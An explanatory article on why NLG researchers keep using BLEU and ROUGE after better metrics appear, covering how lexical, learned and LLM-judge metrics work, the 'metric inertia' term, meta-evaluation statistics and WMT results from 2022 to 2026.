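# Metric inertia in natural language generation research: why old evaluation metrics stay in use after better ones appear

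## How generated text is scored

Metric inertia is the continued use of an established metric after a better one for the same purpose has become available. Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer, including translation, summarisation, dialogue and free-form question answering. Researchers in all these areas need a way to tell whether a new system writes better than the last one. Criticism of metric inertia in NLG mostly concerns BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), which score a machine's text by counting the words it shares with a human-written text. Judging whether these two metrics are outdated requires knowing what they and their rivals compute.

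A spam filter can be scored by counting how often it is right, because each email either is spam or isn't. Generated text is harder to score because it has no single correct answer. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues noted in *BLEU* (2002) that a source sentence typically has many "perfect" translations, which can differ in their words or only in word order. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao make the same point in *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) about summaries and about dialogue, where one remark allows several sensible replies. Evaluators usually work around this by comparing the output with a reference, a text written by a human. But a reference is only one of many acceptable answers, and an output can look nothing like it and still be right.

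A text can also be bad in more than one way. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) gives three machine answers to the question of how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The first asserts that jellyfish do have brains, which is false. The second describes them as simple invertebrates with short lives, which doesn't answer the question. The third explains the network of nerve cells that lets them function. All three are in decent English, so fluency doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, a judge needs more than one quality criterion, which is a named property of a text. The first answer fails on factual accuracy and the second on relevance.

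Papers use the names of these criteria inconsistently, so two that both report "fluency" may have measured different things. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), which put a list of criteria to people who build NLG systems, described fluent text as text that "flows well" and does not read as a string of unconnected parts. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) applies fluency to single sentences and puts overall flow under coherence. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, found more than 200 different terms for aspects of quality in 165 papers.

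There are broadly three ways to score generated text. People can read and judge it (human evaluation). A program can compute a score (an automatic metric). Or someone can prompt a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to judge it (an LLM judge).

### Human evaluation

In the simplest kind of human evaluation, people see one text at a time and rate it on a scale, often from 1 to 5, either overall or for one criterion. These ratings can be inconsistent because one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4. Alternatively, people see two or more texts side by side and say which is better. Celikyilmaz and colleagues report that comparison has in some cases produced better agreement between judges, but it shows only which system is better, and both may be poor. It also becomes expensive with many systems, since ten systems make 45 pairs.

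A third method asks trained annotators to mark errors. The best-known scheme in translation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators label each error by type and severity. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes one company's version, in which a minor error counts as one penalty point, a major error as five and a critical error as ten, and the total is divided by the sentence's length.

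Scores also depend on who the judges are. Papineni and colleagues had two groups of ten people rate English translations of Chinese sentences from 1 to 5. The translations came from machines and from two human translators, only one of whom was a native English speaker. The first group, native English speakers who judged readability and fluency, saw a clear difference between the two human translators. The second group, bilinguals who could read the Chinese, could not reliably tell them apart. Papineni and colleagues attributed this to the bilinguals paying more attention to adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning survives. Both groups' ratings seem valid, since they focused on different qualities of the translations.

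Human evaluation is slow and expensive. It can take weeks or months, and the labour can't be reused on the next version of the system. Developers who change their systems every day want daily results, and automatic metrics grew out of that need.

### Counting shared words: BLEU, ROUGE and chrF

IBM researchers designed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", to stand in for human judges of translation when developers needed quick or frequent results. It is based on precision, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference translation.

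Plain precision is easy to fool. The output "the the the the the the the" consists entirely of a word that occurs in the reference "the cat is on the mat", so its precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count: a word earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice there, and the clipped precision falls to 2/7. The same rule applies to longer n-grams:

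pₙ = (clipped number of matching n-grams) ÷ (number of n-grams in the output)

BLEU computes this for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Single-word matches show roughly whether the right content is there, and longer matches show whether it comes in a natural order. BLEU combines the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Precision drops steeply as n grows, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect single-word precision.

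Precision alone also favours very short outputs. The two-word output "of the" can have perfect precision against a sentence of sixteen words. Recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers, would normally catch this, but BLEU allows several references at once, and a translation that recovered all their wordings would be terrible ("I always invariably perpetually do"). So BLEU has a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the output's length c and the reference's length r:

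BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

When there are several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the output. If the output is "of the" and the reference has sixteen words, the penalty is e^(−7), which is less than 0.001. The final score lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

Now suppose the reference is "the meeting was moved to Friday", and two systems produce the outputs below.

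| | A: "the meeting was moved to Thursday" | B: "they rescheduled the meeting for Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ (single words) | 5/6 | 3/6 |
| p₂ | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| p₃ | 3/4 | 0 |
| p₄ | 2/3 | 0 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.76 | 0 |

A's four precisions multiply to 1/3, and the fourth root of 1/3 gives a score of about 0.76. B shares "the", "meeting" and "Friday" with the reference but no run of three words, so its three-word precision is zero, which makes its whole score zero. A therefore scores higher than B, even though A gives the wrong day for the meeting.

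Smoothing adjusts the counts so that no precision is exactly zero, which reduces this effect without reversing it. A common method adds one to the numerator and denominator of each precision for n = 2 to 4, giving A a score of about 0.80 and B about 0.30. Sai and colleagues give a published example of the same problem, using a French sentence in which the speaker loves grapefruit best and another person loves bananas best. The English reference calls the grapefruit "my most loved fruit". One output wrongly says "my most expensive fruit" but differs from the reference in only that one word. Another, which uses "my favorite fruit" and "her most beloved", is correct but overlaps less with the reference.

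Papineni and colleagues, who invented BLEU, never meant it for single sentences. They wrote that it only needs to match human judgment on average over a test corpus. BLEU therefore adds up the matches over the whole test set before dividing. If one system had produced both A and B, for two sentences of a test set, the pooled precisions would be 8/12, 5/10, 3/8 and 2/6, and BLEU would be 0.45, even though some of B's own precisions are zero.

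How well the failures cancel depends on the test set. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but other systems lose points in similar ways on other sentences, and using translators with different styles helps even out the losses. That was the original argument, and it seems sound for random errors. It is weaker for a system that habitually rewords, because that system loses a little on many sentences, and a bigger test set won't correct this.

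The size of a BLEU score also means little by itself. In the original experiments, the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, scored human-written image captions against other people's captions of the same images. On the 100-point scale, the humans scored 19.5 and a captioning system scored 30.3. People describe a picture in more varied words than a machine does, and that variety does not raise a BLEU score.

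ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for summarisation, turns the fraction around. A summary's main job is to cover what matters, so ROUGE divides by the length of the reference and measures recall:

ROUGE-N = (number of matching n-grams) ÷ (number of n-grams in the reference)

ROUGE-L = (length of the longest common subsequence) ÷ (number of words in the reference)

N is usually 1 or 2. The longest common subsequence is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The output "the meeting was moved" would have a word precision of 4/4 but a ROUGE-1 of 4/6, because it leaves out the day given in the six-word reference. Recall has the opposite weakness, since a long enough output will contain almost all the words in any reference, so many ROUGE programs also report precision and a combined figure, the F-score.

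ROUGE penalizes the two sentences about the meeting less than BLEU does, but it also wrongly scores A above B. ROUGE-1 is 5/6 for A and 3/6 for B, and ROUGE-2 is 4/5 for A and 1/5 for B. ROUGE-L is 5/6 for A and 3/6 for B, whose longest common subsequence with the reference is "the meeting Friday".

chrF (2015) is a third lexical-overlap metric, designed for translation. It compares runs of characters, so "moved" gets partial credit against "moving", and it combines precision with recall.

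### Scoring with trained networks: BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET

None of these three metrics accounts for the similar meanings of "rescheduled" and "moved". Learned metrics are designed to do so, using a neural network that has already learned a good deal about word meaning from large amounts of text.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed a general metric for generated text and tested it on translation and image captions. It uses BERT, a network that Google researchers trained to fill in missing words, or a relative of BERT. For every word or piece of a word, the network produces a vector, a long list of numbers, which depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then goes through the reference, finds for each piece the most similar piece of the output (by the cosine of the angle between their vectors), and averages these best similarities. That gives recall. Starting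 from the output gives precision, and the two combine into an F-score:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One option gives rare words more weight than common ones. Another spreads out the raw scores, which fall within a narrow range. The program measures b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and reports (score − b) ÷ (1 − b). If b is 0.85, a raw score of 0.94 becomes 0.60. This makes the scores easier to read without changing how systems rank.

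Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Matching by vectors is meant to correct such errors, and it should help output B in the same way. It is less clear whether it would penalize A enough. "Thursday" and "Friday" appear in nearly the same contexts, so their vectors are probably close together, and nothing in the network's training marks the day as the most important part of this sentence.

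BERTScore involves no human ratings. BLEURT does. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, wanted a metric for English sentences that would learn from a few thousand ratings and still work on new kinds of text. Their method has two stages:

- They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and damaged or reworded them, by filling gaps with BERT, by translating them into another language and back, and by dropping words. This made about 6.5 million altered versions. BERT then practised predicting several measures of how each pair differed, among them BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, and whether one sentence contradicted the other.
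- They then trained the network on human ratings, so that it takes a reference and an output and predicts the rating a person would give.

Sellam and colleagues trained their metric partly on scores from the older metrics it was meant to improve on. They tested it on translation and on sentences generated from structured data.

COMET, also from 2020, scores only translations, and it uses the source sentence as well as the output and the reference. A network trained on many languages turns all three into vectors in a common space. In the main design, the program multiplies and subtracts these vectors to highlight where the output differs from the source and from the reference, and a second, smaller network uses the result to predict a human score. When the reference is a free translation, the metric can still check the output against the source.

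Rei and colleagues trained three versions of COMET, each on a different kind of human judgment. One learned from about 173,000 translations to predict how much editing a person would need to do to fix the output. Another learned to predict MQM scores from 12,000 customer-support messages. The third learned from pairs in which people had rated one translation higher than the other, and was trained to place the better translation closer to the source and the reference than the worse one. COMET is therefore a family of metrics, and the meaning of a score depends on the kind of human judgment used to train that version.

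### Asking a language model: LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. It is given instructions in ordinary language and the text to be scored, and it returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied the method for chat assistants, whose open-ended answers have no reference text to match words against. The paper describes three kinds of prompt: the judge can compare two answers and pick the better one or call a tie, score a single answer, or do either with a reference solution. The reference solution matters most on questions the judge might get wrong itself. On a set of mathematics answers, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

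When a language model judges text, details that should be irrelevant can change its verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 picked the same answer only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agreed. They also padded answers by repeating a list in other words. Two of their three judge models preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. Newer models have long since surpassed these 2023 models, but running each comparison in both orders is still an easy precaution.

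*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) scores summaries and dialogue without a reference, using a prompt much like the instruction sheet for a human rater. The prompt explains the task (rate one summary of a news article), names and defines one criterion, such as coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and lists steps to follow: read the article and find its main points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score. The model writes these steps itself from the definition. The prompt ends with the article, the summary and a blank for the score.

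Models tend to answer such forms with whole numbers, often the same one, which leaves many texts tied. G-Eval gets round this by weighting each possible score by the probability the model gives it:

score = Σ p(s) × s, summed over the possible scores s

If a model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4, the weighted average is 3.4. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran the prompt twenty times and used the frequency of each score instead.

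Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that ratings work better when the judge explains them than when it gives only a number, as it does in G-Eval. They also found that the evaluation steps the judge writes for itself do not always help.

A language model may also favour text written by language models when scoring. Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than summaries by freelance writers, even for articles where human judges preferred the writers' versions. They described this result as preliminary, and the human judges rarely agreed with each other on these summaries, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is bias.

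Other groups train a model specifically for judging instead of prompting a general one. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several such judges, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, which takes a scoring guide along with the text. Like BLEURT and COMET, these judges are networks trained to evaluate text. Users can change the criterion for a judge like Prometheus by rewriting the guide, whereas COMET predicts only the kind of score it was trained on.

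## What counts as metric inertia

Researchers complained about the persistence of old metrics well before anyone called it inertia. In *Why do we still use 18-year old BLEU?*, Reiter (2020) pointed out that translation systems had changed radically since 2002 while the usual way of scoring them had not. Every year, many entries in the contest for new metrics at WMT, a machine translation conference, matched human judgments more closely than BLEU did, but Reiter wrote that everyone outside the contest still used BLEU. Caglayan and colleagues made much the same observation that year about both translation and image captioning.

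Sai and colleagues, also in 2020, plotted yearly citations of several early metrics and marked when major criticisms came out. The criticisms had no visible effect on citations. Reiter thought there were plenty of alternatives and suspected that researchers preferred a familiar way of keeping score, but Sai and colleagues thought the old metrics stayed popular because nothing else was feasible. Human evaluation was too slow, and only about ten automatic metrics were in use between 2002 and 2014. If they are right, "inertia" is the wrong word for much of that period, because researchers had little to switch to.

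That excuse has since weakened. Sai and colleagues counted at least 36 new metrics from 2015 onwards, yet Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023) found in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that improved ways of evaluating text "are rarely widely adopted".

### The term and its two wordings

The term "metric inertia" comes from Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Order in the Evaluation Court*, a January 2026 survey of evaluation in 3,334 NLG papers. In the abstract, they apply it to the continued wide use of general-purpose metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE "without empirical justification". They later describe inertia as the misapplication of outdated metrics to new tasks, and in the conclusion they refer to a "reluctance to adopt newer, more appropriate tools".

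In October 2026 Yang and colleagues published a revised version as *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* in the proceedings of EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. They define metric inertia as a reluctance to *discontinue* lexical-overlap metrics. In the new abstract, they add that papers typically report newer metrics alongside the old ones rather than in place of them, and they drop the phrase about empirical justification.

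The change from "adopt" to "discontinue" matters because the October wording covers a translation researcher who starts reporting COMET but keeps reporting BLEU. The January wording arguably doesn't, since this researcher has adopted the newer metric.

Saying that BLEU is used "without empirical justification" seems too broad, at least for translation. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. The evidence supported BLEU for its intended use, the diagnostic evaluation of translation systems. It did not support using BLEU outside translation, to judge individual texts, or to test scientific hypotheses.

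Yang and colleagues also narrowed the term by removing the spread of BLEU and ROUGE to new tasks, which it had included in January. In October they discussed that spread under a separate heading, together with the habit of using one metric as a stand-in for many quality criteria.

In both versions, "reluctance" is still a claim about motive, and a survey of published papers gives little direct evidence of motive. The results table looks the same whether a researcher included a BLEU score out of habit, because a reviewer asked for it, or because earlier papers on the subject give only BLEU.

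### Four patterns in one count

An old metric can appear in a paper in at least four ways:

- It is the only evidence. A new translation system scores 31 on BLEU, the previous one scored 29, and the authors conclude that the new one translates better.
- It is the main evidence, with newer metrics beside it. The authors report COMET too, but they used BLEU to choose the final version of their system, and the abstract announces the two-point gain in BLEU.
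- It is a secondary figure. The authors base their claim on COMET or on human judges, and include BLEU so that readers can compare the system with older ones.
- It has spread to a task for which nobody designed it. The authors are building a chatbot, say, and score its replies with BLEU.

The spread to new tasks can overlap with any of the other three, since a chatbot paper may rely on BLEU entirely or mention it in passing. Sai and colleagues report that as image captioning, question generation and dialogue became popular, researchers took over the metrics they already had. BLEU cannot check some requirements of these tasks, such as whether a question generated from a passage is answerable or whether a dialogue system with a practical goal reaches it. *BEAMetrics* (2021) describes a general tendency to carry a metric from one task to another "in apparent ignorance of its limited scope".

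If a survey records which metrics each paper used, each of the four patterns adds one to BLEU's total. Yang and colleagues had language models list the automatic metrics in each paper but did not ask them which metric the conclusion depended on. Such a list can show that papers report old and new metrics together, but it can't by itself show that BLEU and ROUGE persist as "primary indicators", the October abstract's phrase.

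Keyword searches and citation counts are cruder ways of measuring metric use. In *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) searched papers for keywords, and warn that such a search can match terms in a related work section. A paper that mentions BLEU only to criticise it could then count as using it. Citation counts have the same problem, and they also rise when the field publishes more.

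Counting the papers that report a metric can also hide a real change. If 100 translation papers from 2019 all relied on BLEU alone, and 100 from 2026 all relied on COMET and printed BLEU for comparison, BLEU's share would be 100% in both years even though practice had changed completely.

Telling the patterns apart requires reading how authors justify their choice of metrics, and they often give little justification. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found no stated reason for 76.9% of the metric uses it examined. For another 10.3%, the stated reason was that previous work had done the same.

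### Conditions for calling it inertia

To accuse researchers of inertia is to imply that they should have done something else. That is only fair if all of the following are true:

- A better metric exists for the purpose at hand.
- The better metric is available and affordable for the language and task.
- The authors could have known about it.
- The old metric still carries the conclusion.

The words "for the purpose at hand" matter because a metric that is better for one job may not be better for another. This is true even of versions of the same metric. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) mentions a study of scientific article summaries in which versions of ROUGE that count longer n-grams, particularly three-word sequences, agreed better with human judges. Showing that one metric is better than another also requires human judgments to compare them with. Schmidtová and colleagues note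 that WMT provides these on a large scale for translation and that most other NLG tasks have nothing comparable. Inertia is therefore easier to prove in a translation paper than in one on, say, story generation.

Price, computing requirements and coverage can rule out a metric that is better in principle. BLEU runs in seconds on an ordinary laptop. COMET needs a large neural network and scores only translations, and a commercial LLM judge costs money for every text.

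In the easy cases, publication dates show whether researchers could have known about a better metric. COMET came out in 2020, so a 2019 paper can't be faulted for leaving it out. Later cases are a matter of degree. With dozens of new metrics to choose from, a researcher could easily know that something better than ROUGE existed without knowing which one to trust.

A reader can often check whether a paper's conclusion depends on the old metric by removing that metric's scores and seeing whether the remaining evidence still supports the claim.

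### Hard cases

Reporting BLEU beside COMET isn't inertia if COMET or human judges support the claim without BLEU. For translation, Yang and colleagues recommend reporting COMET, or the newer learned metric MetricX, as the main measure and keeping BLEU only for comparison with earlier work. A survey like theirs still counts papers that follow this advice as BLEU users, so BLEU's share of translation papers would rise to 100% if every translation researcher followed it.

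The case is different when the metrics disagree. Suppose a new system scores higher than its rival on BLEU but lower on COMET. If the authors claim an improvement anyway and have no other evidence, their conclusion rests on BLEU, even though the table also reports COMET.

Authors may also claim that their system beats one from 2016 when all that survives of the older system is a published BLEU score. Comparing BLEU scores is weak evidence for that claim, but the authors can't compute COMET for translations they don't have, so inertia isn't why they use BLEU.

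Using an old metric isn't inertia when no learned metric covers the language being evaluated. COMET's underlying model was trained on many languages but by no means all, and for the rest, BLEU or chrF may be the best automatic metric available.

It can be hard to tell whether a learned metric covers a language, because it will usually produce a number for a sentence in almost any language, whether or not the number means anything. We count a language as covered if someone has compared the metric's scores with human judgments in that language or a closely related one. The exemption ends once someone builds and tests a suitable metric. It excuses only the choice of metric. BLEU is no more accurate when there is nothing better, and the authors could still ask a few speakers of the language to judge a sample.

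An output that gives the wrong day for a meeting can still score well on ROUGE, and in their checklist for authors, Yang and colleagues warn against using lexical overlap to support claims of factual consistency. Metrics designed to measure factual consistency now exist. QAFactEval (2022) uses questions and answers to test whether a summary is consistent with its source, and MiniCheck (2024) checks generated text against source documents. A summarisation paper from 2026 that uses ROUGE to support a claim of factual accuracy is about as clear a case of inertia as there is, provided one of these metrics works for its language and type of text.

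A paper from 2005 that made the same argument would have been just as wrong, but it would not have been a case of metric inertia, because no such metric was available then. Misuse and inertia are separate faults, and fixing one doesn't always fix the other. Researchers who replaced ROUGE with BERTScore would be using a newer metric, but Yang and colleagues also advise against BERTScore as the main evidence of factual accuracy, since a text can be similar to the reference and still be false. They accept ROUGE as a baseline for how much of the important content a summary covers, which is much closer to what ROUGE measures.

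A developer who rewrites part of a translation program to make it faster can check that nothing broke by running the old and new versions on the same test set and comparing their BLEU scores. If the score falls from 34.1 to 12.6, something has gone wrong. BLEU was made for this kind of check and is good enough for it, since speed matters more here than fine distinctions in quality. Schmidtová and colleagues still regard cheap automatic metrics as a necessity in development.

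BLEU has limits even as a routine check on a new version of a program. If the new version should produce exactly the same text, comparing the two output files directly is a better test than any metric, since different outputs can have the same BLEU score. If the score rises by half a point and the developer publishes a paper saying that the program translates better, the developer is now using BLEU to back a scientific claim, which is one of the uses that Reiter's review found the evidence did not support. Routine checks mostly stay inside a laboratory, so surveys of published papers miss most of them.

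### Saturation and Goodhart's law

Benchmark saturation can look like metric inertia. It occurs when a test becomes too easy to distinguish between systems. If ten systems each answer 98 or 99 of 100 questions correctly, the scoring may be accurate, and the remedy is harder questions. With metric inertia, the scoring needs to change, though the test may be as hard as ever.

The two can be hard to tell apart, because an outdated metric may also stop separating systems. Gehrmann and colleagues observe that the outputs of neural systems often no longer differ in the surface features that older metrics rely on. Two systems might then have nearly equal BLEU scores even though one makes far more errors of meaning. Harder source texts might not reveal the difference, but a metric that responds to such errors would.

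The other problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. If developers keep tuning their systems for BLEU, the systems may get better at imitating the wording of references without translating any better. Yang and colleagues warn of this in both versions of their paper. In January they worried that leaderboards would lead researchers to overfit to outdated metrics, and in October that the field might optimise for "surface-level reference mimicry".

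Inertia makes the effect described by Goodhart's law more likely, because it gives developers more time to exploit the same metric's weaknesses. But each can occur without the other. Authors can use BLEU out of inertia to evaluate a system that nobody tuned to score well on it. A new metric can also become less reliable as soon as developers start training systems to maximise it, so a field that moved from BLEU to COMET would still have to watch for this effect.

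## Whether the newer metrics are better

Continuing to use old metrics is inertia only if the newer ones are better. In translation, scores from the best LLM judges now match human ratings more closely than BLEU scores do. COMET's record is less clear, since it easily outperformed BLEU in 2022 but did worse than BLEU in 2025. There is less evidence for other tasks.

### Testing a metric against people

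Researchers test metrics by meta-evaluation, in which they ask people to rate machine-written texts, run the metric on the same texts and measure how well the two sets of scores agree. At the system level, they average each system's scores and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. At the segment level, they check whether it ranks individual texts, usually sentences or paragraphs, as people do.

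The choice of statistic matters a good deal. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) lists the common ones for comparing systems. Pearson's r measures how closely a plot of metric scores against human scores follows a straight line. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ depend only on how the scores rank the systems. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do, so guessing would score about 50%.

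A single very bad system can inflate Pearson's r. Suppose people and a metric score five systems like this:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 33 |
| Q | 81 | 32 |
| R | 82 | 31 |
| S | 83 | 30 |
| T | 40 | 10 |

The metric ranks the four good systems in exactly the reverse order, but r is still 0.98 because T scores far below the others on both scales. Without T, r is −1. Pairwise accuracy is only 40%, because the metric correctly orders only four of the ten pairs, the ones that include T.

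Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that outliers among real translation systems had often led researchers to trust a metric too much. Developers usually need to choose between two decent systems, and a metric that can only identify a terrible one doesn't help them do that.

Pairwise accuracy treats a near tie and a landslide alike. WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy, which starts from two significance tests on each pair of systems, one with the human scores and one with the metric's. It then compares the p-values:

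soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

If the one-sided p-value is 0.02 for the human ratings and 0.40 for the metric, the pair of systems scores 0.62. The metric ranks the two systems in the right order but barely separates them, even though people clearly preferred one.

A metric can compare systems reliably but single texts unreliably because averaging reduces random error, which was the original argument for BLEU. Suppose one system is truly 2 points better than another, and the metric's errors on individual comparisons are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single text, the metric picks the better system about 54% of the time. Over 400 texts, the standard deviation of the average error shrinks to 1 point, and the metric picks the better system about 98% of the time.

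The reverse can happen too. A metric that consistently overrates one system might still rank most texts sensibly while getting that system's place wrong.

The human ratings are also noisy, so no metric could agree with them perfectly. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes ten professional annotators who scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. Experts then revised the scores and averaged them into a final standard. In comparisons of two translations, the annotators' preferences matched that standard only 55% of the time on average, although it was built from their own scores. Tencent's LLM judge matched it 60% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators.

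### The case against BLEU and ROUGE

As early as 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and gave two counterexamples. In a 2005 Arabic–English translation contest, the entry that people rated best came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing among machine-generated phrases and editing the result. In the other case, BLEU badly underrated Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, compared with systems that had learned from data.

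Both counterexamples compare systems of different kinds. Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems that work in similar ways.

They also pointed out how little BLEU constrains word order. One can cut an output between any two neighbouring words that don't match a neighbouring pair in the reference, then rearrange the pieces without lowering the score. An output that falls into ten such pieces has 10!, or about 3.6 million, orderings that score at least as well, most of them gibberish.

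The evidence was worse outside translation. Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics...*, compared BLEU, ROUGE and other metrics with people's judgments of computer-generated weather forecasts. The metrics gave some indication of how well the forecasts were written, though the evidence for this was weaker than Reiter and Belz would have liked. The metrics did not usefully measure content, which is a serious failing for weather forecasts because one wrong word can give the opposite wind direction.

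*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) tested 21 metrics on descriptions of restaurants and hotels that three systems had written from structured data. The metrics reflected human ratings of individual sentences only weakly, and their performance varied by system and dataset. They were better at comparing whole systems, though three systems are a small basis for that claim. They were also better at finding plainly bad sentences, which seems useful to anyone debugging a system. The weak results on individual sentences agree with Reiter's 2018 review of BLEU.

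In image captioning, Caglayan and colleagues gave every picture in a test set the same caption. That caption scored 30.6 on BLEU, almost two-thirds of a strong captioning model's 47.9, because captions share so many stock phrases.

None of these studies shows that another metric would do better. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU", provides that evidence for translation. It compares metrics with expert MQM annotations of translated news, social media posts, e-commerce texts and chat in three language pairs. Google's MetricX ranked 85% of system pairs as the experts did, compared with 84% for COMET, 73% for chrF and 71% for BLEU.

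A gap of 13 percentage points is large when guessing is right 50% of the time. On this evidence, a researcher working on those languages in 2023 could download a clearly better metric than BLEU for free.

### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

Three years later the order had changed. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems in each. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The system column shows soft pairwise accuracy. The segment column shows how often a metric agreed with a human rater about which of two translations of the same source text was better, or that they were tied.

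| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Word-vector similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Lexical overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Lexical overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | Word-vector similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

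The best LLM judges beat BLEU by six to eight points at ranking systems. The metrics trained on human ratings, which had won in 2022, scored below BLEU at both levels.

The change of statistic doesn't explain this, because BLEU still scored higher than COMET, 77% to 70%, when Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis with plain pairwise accuracy, the measure used in 2022. They suggest several other causes. They had chosen source texts for their difficulty, and the segments were now paragraphs instead of sentences, so each language pair had fewer of them. The languages were also more varied, from Czech to Bhojpuri and Maasai, and so was the quality of the translations.

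COMET lost its lead over BLEU partly because some developers tune their translation systems to score well on COMET or similar metrics, which then overrate those systems. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, COMET rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU stayed at 0.769. COMET drew level with BLEU but did not regain its earlier lead.

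The segment results are harder to interpret. LLM judges did poorly, but most of the other metrics scored so close together that their order means little. A control metric that used only the translation, without the source or the reference, scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1, even though it couldn't measure whether a translation was accurate. Ties may also have hurt the LLM judges, because the scoring method can treat small differences as ties but can't break a tie.

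In 2026, LLM judges led at both levels. The *Hy-MT3* report reproduces results from the WMT26 findings for eight priority language pairs:

| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |

SpBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words. The segment column now gives a correlation between differences in scores, so the two years' segment figures aren't comparable. The new measure may suit LLM judges better, and the judges have also improved, but it isn't possible to say how much each contributed.

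At the system level, chrF was still ahead of COMET and only 0.034 behind Gemini, a very good result for a metric that counts matching characters. But Gemini was far better at choosing between individual translations, an ability developers need if they want to find or fix bad ones.

The quality of the references affects how well lexical overlap metrics work. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where human raters ranked the reference above every machine with pairs where they ranked it in the middle. BLEU's system-level score was 0.151 lower in the second group and chrF's was 0.152 lower, while COMET's was only 0.043 lower and GPT-4.1's 0.030 lower. As machine translations become better than the human references, metrics that measure similarity to the reference will score some of the best systems too low.

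The task description for WMT26 (2026) said references would come from edited machine translations or synthetic generation. This could distort the overlap scores in either direction. An edited translation keeps much of the wording of the system that produced it, so chrF may favour that system and others like it. If that system was also the best one, the bias would have made chrF look more accurate than it is.

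Adding references may help too. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) tested several varied references in place of one on three kinds of generation task, and it argues that poor evaluation is partly due to the references. BLEU can use multiple references, but most test sets provide only one.

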